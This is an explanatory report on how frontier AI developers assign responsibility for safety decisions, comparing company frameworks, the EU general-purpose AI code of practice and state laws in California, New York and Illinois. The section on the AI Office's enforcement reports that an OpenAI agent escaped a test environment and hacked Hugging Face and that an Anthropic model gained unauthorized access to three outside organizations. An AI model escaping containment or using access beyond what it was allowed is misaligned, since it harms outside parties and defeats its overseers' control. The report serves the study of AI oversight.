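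Microsoft, Meta, xAI and G42 published frameworks or drafts in February 2025. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of the AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the assessment and a recommendation. The company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also cover the framework. At Meta, research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards.

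xAI planned to appoint a risk owner for each main danger, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but left it unclear who would approve a release. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board. Despite its name, this is a management committee. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, and it oversees the company's frontier models, including their risk assessments.

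### Who judges the risk, and who writes down the objections

Anthropic and OpenAI both give the final decision to their chief executive, who is responsible for the company's products and so has a strong interest in releasing them. Anthropic adds a second person to the decision, but in 2024 that person was also its chief scientist. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of company leaders, and its framework does not bar leaders with a product to release from serving on it.

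Google DeepMind's councils are harder to classify because senior staff from several parts of the company can sit on them. G42's committee comes closest to a separate second line because a general counsel and a head of technology risk do not normally build models. However, they may need a lot of help to understand model tests.

Suppose a biologist at Anthropic thinks that a test of weapons knowledge was too easy to fail, so the model's low score means little. The biologist can say so in the internal feedback on the next Risk Report. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust should all receive that feedback, even if the people who wrote the report disagree with it. The writers may also use the feedback to improve the report, but this could make the original objection look already resolved.

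At OpenAI, a biologist's doubt about test results may appear in the Capabilities Report as a note on how to interpret them. The company promises to document the reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI has not promised to record the views of members who disagree. Leadership does not have to reply in writing when it rejects the group's advice, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so at least some of them could notice if leadership did not follow it.

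Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contains no comparable commitment to record objections. The company's councils may record them anyway, but it could stop doing so without breaking the framework, and nobody outside would know.

### Safety researchers or a separate challenger

None of these companies argues in its framework against having a chief risk officer. Readers have to infer their case for relying on researchers from the reasons the companies give for other choices, and that case is fairly good.

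Anthropic found that predefined tests could miss new dangers and that specific methods went out of date as research advanced. Testing every three months had also led its teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It therefore bases its decisions on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Someone who has not worked with the tests would struggle to make that judgment and could easily accept a reassuring score at face value.

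Proponents of a separate challenger accept most of this but, like Schuett, give more weight to the builders' incentives. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI add that independent oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries. They say AI companies may need it more as capabilities and competition increase, and they want a framework to specify who does each job and who verifies how it is done.

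Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives some support to both sides. Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses on its policy page:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced a test of autonomy that the policy had specified, without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model to perform well, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
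- The tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

The third lapse is the kind of mistake researchers are good at finding. An ordinary compliance officer could have confirmed that the tests took place without noticing that they might understate the model's abilities. Anthropic's staff had recorded the problem in an internal report.

A separate challenger would want to question Anthropic's response to the other lapses. The company judged that all four had posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and it dropped the requirement for a numerical safety margin because it could not predict one confidently. These decisions may have been right, and the three-day delay was short. But Anthropic itself decided that the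 requirements it had missed were too strict, and its framework did not assign anyone independent of management to argue otherwise.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because writing an assessment and accepting the risk are different jobs. Researchers have to do most of the writing, but the chief executive and a chief scientist need not be the only people who decide whether to accept the risk. Anthropic's written feedback provides some of what a separate challenger would, with little extra effort, but it depends on employees being willing to criticize a report that their most senior managers are about to approve.

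### Scoring the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they give a percentage, quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, following an earlier proposal from their own organization. A company that rejects that proposal has some reason to reject the scores, though it can see the reasoning behind each one.

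Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
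| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Overall | 54% | 18% | 36 |

The four areas seem to count equally toward the total, since their ceilings average 53.75%, which rounds to the overall figure of 54%.

Governance covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. It has by far the largest gap between companies' scores and the ceiling, which suggests that most companies could improve their scores without inventing new practices. Stelling and colleagues' explanation is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risks do not exist yet. The ceiling may be slightly too high, though, because it combines parts of several companies' arrangements and nobody has shown that they would work together.

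Scores for independent oversight are particularly low. The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% for involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues add that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto, and that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks because it recorded only whether each company addressed the subject.

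G42 received 25% for an executive risk officer, as did Microsoft and Cohere, because it mentions a related role without describing it in detail. The role is probably one of the seats on its Frontier AI Governance Board, such as the head of technology risk. Anthropic received 75% because it documents a similar position, the Responsible Scaling Officer, at length.

The 50-point difference between G42 and Anthropic largely reflects how their arrangements are described. A ranking on independence could easily reverse their order, since G42's head of technology risk presumably does not run research, while Anthropic's officer did in 2024. A company can therefore score well for a risk officer who is also a risk owner. G42 may have earned credit for its committee under other criteria, so this one score does not cover its whole arrangement.

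Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, that they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. A company can do real work in an area where it scores low. OpenAI evidently scored 0% for a risk officer, yet by May 2026 it had both a head of preparedness and a chief compliance officer, who appear in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to comply with the new laws. A company can also score high for a committee that rarely meets. The study relied on published frameworks, and checking how often a committee meets would require reading its minutes or interviewing its members.

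The scores may also become harder to interpret over time. When these companies wrote their first frameworks, they risked little more than embarrassment if they broke a detailed promise. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer might delete the details that earn a high score, even if the staff work as before.

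## The EU code of practice and its rules on who is responsible, from July 2025

Under the voluntary frameworks, a company could put a research leader in charge of its safety framework, as Anthropic did. The EU code of practice discourages combining these roles. It sets out four responsibilities for managing systemic risk and a standard way to assign them, in which the executive who monitors the risk does not also run research or product development. A company can assign them differently, but it will probably have to justify doing so.

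### A voluntary way to comply with a binding law

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the final text on an unofficial website. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers whose models carry systemic risk, and it contains the rules on responsibilities, model reports and records.

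The AI Act legally requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies that sign the code agree to do this in a particular way. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission had confirmed the code as an official compliance tool by 1 August 2025, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

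The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026 but at first cover only new models. The office must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules on models already on the market when the rules took effect, according to EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a copy of the Commission's press release.

Some 26 companies signed at first, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright rules as an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees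 to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The refusal matters more now that Meta says its Muse Wonder model matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

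### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the code requires a company to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organization. It lists four responsibilities, of which three closely follow the three lines model and the fourth is the board's oversight. For each, the code describes an arrangement that the AI Office will normally accept.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement the code presumes to be adequate |
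| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and limits risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking what they do | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run work that creates the risk |
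| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside help as appropriate |

A company may divide these responsibilities among five levels: the board or another independent body, the top executives, operational teams, internal assurance providers, and external ones such as auditors. The last two are included only "if available", so the basic measure doesn't require a company to set up an internal audit function, although the presumption is hard to meet without one.

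For the first two levels, the code uses the European term "management body", a corporate organ with an executive function (setting strategy and running the company) and a supervisory function (overseeing the executives). Some countries divide these functions between two boards, and others give both to a single body. At an American company, the board of directors would presumably have the supervisory function, and the chief executive and senior officers would have the executive function. But the definition refers to an organ appointed under national law, so it may not include every vice president.

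A company that meets all four conditions, as appropriate for the risks its models pose, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. This presumption is a safe harbor, so a company that meets only three may still comply. But it has to argue that its arrangement is clear and suits the way it is organized, and the AI Office may not accept that argument.

The most demanding condition is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible for" core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. A chief executive is responsible for both, so cannot fill this post. Those assigned ownership of the risk, by contrast, must run the activities that create it. A company therefore needs at least two senior people, with different jobs, who both know a model's risks well.

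The code has lighter rules for small and medium-sized companies and the next size up, which the EU calls small mid-caps. In these companies, one board member can take the main responsibility for oversight. One top executive must still handle support and monitoring, but the code does not repeat the ban on running research. The board can provide assurance by reviewing the company's risk management itself from time to time.

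### An invented company, arranged in two ways

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer with 1,500 employees, is too large for these exceptions. The following arrangement meets the presumption. A risk committee of three outside directors oversees the company's risk management. The head of research and the head of product own the risks. Under the head of research, the manager of the coding models is responsible for the risk that a model helps hackers, and another manager is responsible for biological weapons. A vice president for safety sits on the executive committee, has no part in research or product development, and runs the risk assessments. The head of internal audit has four staff, hires outside specialists for technical reviews, and reports to the risk committee.

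A year later the vice president for safety leaves. The chief executive gives the job to the head of research, who understands the tests better than anyone else on the executive committee. Larkfield no longer meets the presumption because the same person now owns the risk and monitors it, even though every responsibility is still assigned to someone.

The difference would show when a test result is unclear. Suppose a new model scores 38% on a test of hacking skill, and Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards at 40%. A junior researcher thinks the score would rise if the model had better tools, and wants two more weeks to check. In the first arrangement, if the head of research says the launch date is fixed, the vice president for safety can take the disagreement to the chief executive and tell the risk committee. In the second, the head of research would have to object to their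 own schedule. An honest person may well do that, but if the head of research decides against the extra tests, no other executive is responsible for questioning the decision, and the directors may never learn of the doubt.

Larkfield could try to defend the second arrangement under the basic measure by citing its internal auditors and its committee of outside directors. That defense is weak because an auditor who arrives months later cannot delay the launch.

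Two other variations are harder to judge. In the first, the vice president for safety reports to the head of research. Larkfield might still meet the wording of the condition, because the code does not specify whom this executive reports to, but it would meet the purpose much less well. In the second, the vice president also runs a large safety research team that trains experimental models. The code bars responsibility for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, and gives research as an example, but it does not make clear whether safety research counts. This matters because the people who understand dangerous-capability tests often work in such teams.

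The code also gives the monitoring executive more responsibility than some companies do. The presumption includes "conducting risk assessments" under support and monitoring, while risk owners manage the assessment processes. On a natural reading, researchers can run the tests, but an executive outside research is responsible for the assessment based on them. Measure 8.1 does not assign the decision to release a model, so the chief executive can keep it.

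### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A vice president for safety with two assistants and no access to the test results would have formal responsibility without the means to carry it out. Computing power matters because tests for dangerous capabilities run on the same scarce chips as training and customer products. In the Larkfield case, the researcher who wants two more weeks also needs several hundred chips that the product team is counting on.

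The code sets no minimum for any of these resources. The phrase "appropriate for the systemic risks" is open to interpretation, and a company will generally know much better than the AI Office how many people a test requires. Still, the measure gives directors a reason to ask for the figures.

Measure 8.3 commits companies to a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible for risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The code lists possible signs of one:

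- Leaders explain the safety framework clearly to staff.
- People can challenge decisions about risk.
- Incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff know the framework and feel able to raise concerns.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
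- It does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are examples, so a company need not show all of them. Some are easier for an outsider to check than others. A company can produce survey results and the date of an email about whistleblowers, but "clear communication" is mostly a matter of opinion. If nobody uses a reporting channel, staff may have no worries or may be afraid to speak up, and the survey may be the only way to tell which.

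### What goes into a model report

Under Commitment 7, a company must create a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. The report is confidential unless the company chooses otherwise. The first two columns of the table below summarize the measures in Zacherl's copy of the code, and the third lists the staff who would probably have the information.

| Part | Contents | Who is likely to know |
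| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the model (7.1) | Design, training, versions and expected uses; the principles the model should follow; its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user writes anything | Research, engineering and product staff |
| Reasons for going ahead (7.2) | Why the risk is acceptable, with what safety margin; what would undermine that judgment; how the company made the decision | The executives who decided, and the safety team |
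| Evidence (7.3) | Test results and methods; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test; safeguards and their limits; security; plans for the next six months | Safety, security and research staff |
| Outside evaluations (7.4) | Available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any | The safety team and lawyers |
| Wider changes (7.5) | Anything that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a much cheaper training method or a model whose reasoning people find harder to read | Research staff |

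The second part is the most useful for finding out who is really in charge. A company has to describe how it reached its decision, including whether outsiders influenced it, and write down in advance what would prove it wrong. Larkfield might write that its judgment holds only while nobody raises the model's hacking score above 40%. If a user does so in the third month, the company cannot easily dismiss this as a minor surprise.

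The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. Only national security law can justify redactions. A company may take up to 15 business days longer if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead and the wider changes. If Larkfield released a model on Monday, 1 March 2027, it could deliver the full report as late as Monday, 22 March, not counting holidays. During those three weeks, Europeans could be using the model while the AI Office had the company's conclusion but not necessarily the test results behind it.

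A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. Possible grounds include new tools that make the model more capable, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving the same or a similar model. If the company deliberately changes a model it has on the market, it must complete the assessment and update before releasing the changed version. In other cases, it must complete them within a "reasonable amount of time".

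A company must give the AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it. The code defines an update as confirmed once it has all the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Slow approval therefore delays the start of the five days, though a very long delay would exceed the reasonable time for finishing the update. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

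For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model meets the code's criteria for being as safe as an accepted reference model. Epoch AI found a pace of one major release every 110 days. At that pace, a company would often replace its best model within six months, so the regular update is mainly useful for a model that remains among the company's most capable for longer than usual.

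### Records for ten years

Under Measure 10.1, a company must keep four things ready for the AI Office: a detailed description of the model's architecture, an account of how the model fits into larger AI systems, its evaluations with their results, and its safety mitigations. The company must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. Few of the people who tested a model in 2027 will still be on the same team in 2037, so the files have to make sense without them.

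The measure also lists records that a company must "keep track of" to show that it followed the code, including key decisions about systemic risk and the company's reasons for choosing particular methods. A company does not have to keep these in one place and may gather them when the AI Office asks. The ten-year retention period appears before this list, which has no period of its own, so it is uncertain whether a company must keep an email in which an executive overruled the safety team for as long as it keeps the test scores. A careful company would keep both and file them together.

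Under Measure 10.2 of the code, companies publicly release summaries of their framework and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Turning the code into a company document

A company still has to turn these requirements into its own safety framework. METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' frameworks, wrote a template for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone may copy. METR released the first version based on the final code in August 2025. The November version added material from California's SB 53, including a section on risk reports for internal use, and color-coded the text by source. One color marks passages from the code's specific requirements for a framework or from the AI Act, another marks the general description of risk management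 that the code requires, and a third marks passages from the Californian law. METR added the rest, including example methods and good practices.

The colors help a lawyer see which sentences a company could cut without obviously breaking a rule. They could also help a safety researcher defend a passage that the lawyer wants to shorten.

Some of METR's text follows the code almost word for word. Its example company carries out a full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with the same three exceptions. Other passages make a general duty specific enough for staff to follow. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it. METR left a bracketed blank for the company to explain why it chose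 these points.

The August version also suggests a threshold for hacking, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company whose model reaches the threshold would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model, and have to check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities.

METR's section on responsibility covers the same three subjects as Commitment 8 and runs from oversight and ownership to support and assurance. To use it, Larkfield would need to add its own job titles. It might write, "The Vice President for Safety monitors systemic risk and has no responsibility for research or product development." An employee could check that sentence against an organization chart. If Larkfield wrote that "senior leaders" monitor risk "as appropriate", nobody could tell whether it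 met the presumption.

METR warned that it did not consider the November example state of the art and did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The code commits companies to a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that only filled in the example's brackets could fall short of that commitment.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

In the first year, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and companies discussed how to improve risk management (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). These dialogues are still its first choice, but since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever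 is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access outside evaluators receive, what companies do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

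During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned a possible recall. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

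In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

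Public accounts of these requests do not mention who inside the companies is responsible for risk. The additional questions may have covered this, but nothing public indicates that the AI Office has yet examined whether any company meets the presumption in Measure 8.1.

### Criticisms of the code

Companies have complained that the code goes too far, but they do not have to sign it, and Meta, a large American company, refused. The US government still accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. Other companies do face pressure to sign, because signing is expected to bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that declines must also work out for itself what the Act requires.

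Another worry is that the code is too weak to matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued in May 2026 that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement would determine whether companies treated the code as a serious framework or "a voluntary gesture". The office's requests since August suggest that companies will take the code seriously, but requests take little effort to make. A better test will be how the office responds to an unsatisfactory answer.

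Lawyers also dispute what the AI Act covers, and a court may have to decide. The Act exempts research, and both summer incidents happened during testing, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the rules did not apply. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, give this view some support because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and require continuous risk assessment from then on, including before release. The argument that the incidents count is stronger if the model that escaped came from the same training run as one on sale in Europe, and weaker if it was an experiment that the company never meant to release.

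Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made the criticism most relevant to documentation in an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued, in Uuk's summary, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

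The code requires companies to supply five random samples from each relevant test, but five samples can easily miss a problem. Suppose a model does something alarming in 10% of its test runs. An official who read all five samples would have a 41% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, because the chance that none of them shows it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Raising the chance of seeing it to 95% would take 29 samples. The company must also hand over any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, but this depends on the company recognizing that the run matters. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and can now test the model itself if it has enough people with the skill to do so.

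## State laws on published frameworks and reports, September 2025 to July 2026

California's SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework almost entirely to the company and, unlike the EU code, does not describe a division of responsibilities that a company can copy. New York and Illinois later adopted most of SB 53's wording, with additions that matter most to the people who file documents and answer to regulators.

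### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later phases of training. For example, the law covers a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the main training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties apply before the model exists.

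Only a handful of models have passed the threshold so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, many of the covered models will be much less capable than the best ones. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

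The heavier duties apply only to large developers. The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue and is based on the preceding calendar year. A company with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become a large developer in January 2028. Until then, it would have to provide the basic model report but not a framework or risk summaries. Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory with no products for sale could train a model as capable as any other developer's and remain below the threshold.

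### What the framework has to describe

The text that the California Legislature passed requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself;
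- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a change to a model is large enough to need a new model report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- instituting internal governance practices to make sure all this happens;
- managing risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

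SB 53 addresses internal governance in one line. It does not require a chief risk officer, a board committee or an internal audit function, and it does not bar the head of research from judging the risks that research creates. Larkfield, the invented developer, could use the arrangement that fell outside the EU code's presumption and still comply with California law, provided it described that arrangement truthfully.

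The statute leaves it to each company to explain which changes make a model "substantially modified" and so require a new report, which gives companies a good deal of control. A company that releases a small improvement every two weeks could go a long time without having to publish a new report, even if the improvements add up to a large change. Its safety team should probably compare each version with the last one covered by a report, not the previous release.

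A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company may weaken its framework as long as it gives a reason, even an unconvincing one. For up to 30 days, the framework it follows can also differ from the one on its website. A company could drop a promised test on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. A prosecutor might argue that the published version still applied on 5 March, so a careful lawyer would have the company publish the change first.

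### Model reports and internal-use summaries

Every frontier developer's model report must contain seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add its risk summaries and a summary of the other steps it took under its framework for that model. It can put all this in a system card rather than a separate report.

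The developer can publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand. The developer also doesn't have to show that the model passed any test. It could meet the reporting duty by disclosing that the model had crossed a danger threshold and that it had released the model with certain safeguards. Whether the release was lawful would depend on the company's own framework.

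Cal OES must limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The statute requires Cal OES to review incident reports but does not expressly require it to review these summaries. The office's yearly public report does not have to mention them either. Officials may well read every summary, but silence from Cal OES does not necessarily mean that it agrees with the developer's assessment.

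### Three rules that bring lawyers into technical writing

SB 53 also bans large developers from making false or misleading statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks. The ban presumably covers blog posts and interviews with the chief executive, since it isn't limited to the required documents. Honest mistakes are exempt only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A researcher who sincerely believes a claim but hasn't looked at results that contradict it may be acting in good faith but not reasonably.

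In a hypothetical case, Larkfield runs twelve tests of biological knowledge. The model scores below the company's threshold on eleven, and the twelfth is inconclusive because the testing software kept failing. A draft of the model report reads, "The model does not increase the risk of biological weapons." The lawyer asks what supports that sentence, and the researcher concedes that the tests cannot establish it. They instead report the eleven results and explain what happened with the twelfth, which is easier to defend and more useful to readers. Writing that Larkfield "assessed biological risk and considers it acceptable" would have been nearly impossible to prove false, but it would have told the public almost nothing.

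The duty to follow one's own framework creates a similar choice. Suppose a safety researcher writes, "We test every model for hacking skill before any internal use." An engineer who tries out a half-trained model would then put the company in breach. The company's lawyer can ask what the team really does and narrow the promise to testing before more than 50 employees get access, or can change "test" to "generally aim to test". The more precise sentence takes longer to write because somebody has to find out how many employees usually have access and whether the team can finish the tests in time.

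Redactions are the third place where legal and technical staff must work together. A developer may remove material from a published document only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A note might read, "Two paragraphs on laboratory methods removed for public safety." To write that note, the lawyer needs a biologist to identify which details would help someone make a weapon.

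These redaction rules apply only to text that a company removes from a document. If a company leaves an unfavorable result out of a model report's summary from the start, it has nothing to redact, describe or keep for five years. The ban on misleading statements limits such omissions somewhat, because they can make the rest of the summary misleading. But a regulator could enforce the ban only after learning that the result existed.

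### Penalties and who can impose them

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, and cover missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, and failure to follow the developer's framework. A smaller frontier developer breaks the law if it publishes no model report or lies about the danger of its model, but SB 53 sets no fine for these violations. New York and Illinois also limit their main penalties to large developers.

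For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for most developers it would be a much smaller share. The EU's limit for a company of that size is at least 3%. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the attorney general might count ten model releases without a promised test as ten violations. Even a $10 million fine would probably worry a large company less than a public lawsuit in which its own staff explained why they had skipped the test.

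### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. As first enacted, the act prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in the legal database AGORA. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that this version would also have let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety protocol.

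Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the whole text with language close to California's. Some summaries are out of date. Skadden still lists a threshold of 100 people for catastrophic risk and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but neither is in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

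The table compares the three laws for large developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording, from 1 January 2028 |
| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
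| Model report | At or before release | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule, apparently with the regulator's agreement |
| Redactions | Described and justified; full text kept for five years | Same | Same; outside auditors may see the full text |
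| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years, and after material changes | Every year, and after material changes |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Receives filings | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency |

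In all three states the attorney general brings the main enforcement cases.

The words "in detail" in New York's law could make vague drafting riskier. A statement such as "Senior leaders review major risks as appropriate" arguably describes how a company approaches governance, but it is hardly a detailed account of how the company handles it. A developer that wants to use one framework in all three states will have to write it to New York's standard.

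The new office in New York can also make rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as information after an incident. New York's requirements could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature. Cal OES has a narrower power under SB 53. It can let companies meet the incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. The New York office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, while the corresponding passage in SB 53 mentions only incident and employee reports. A lawyer might reasonably check a summary for New York more closely, even if the risks are the same.

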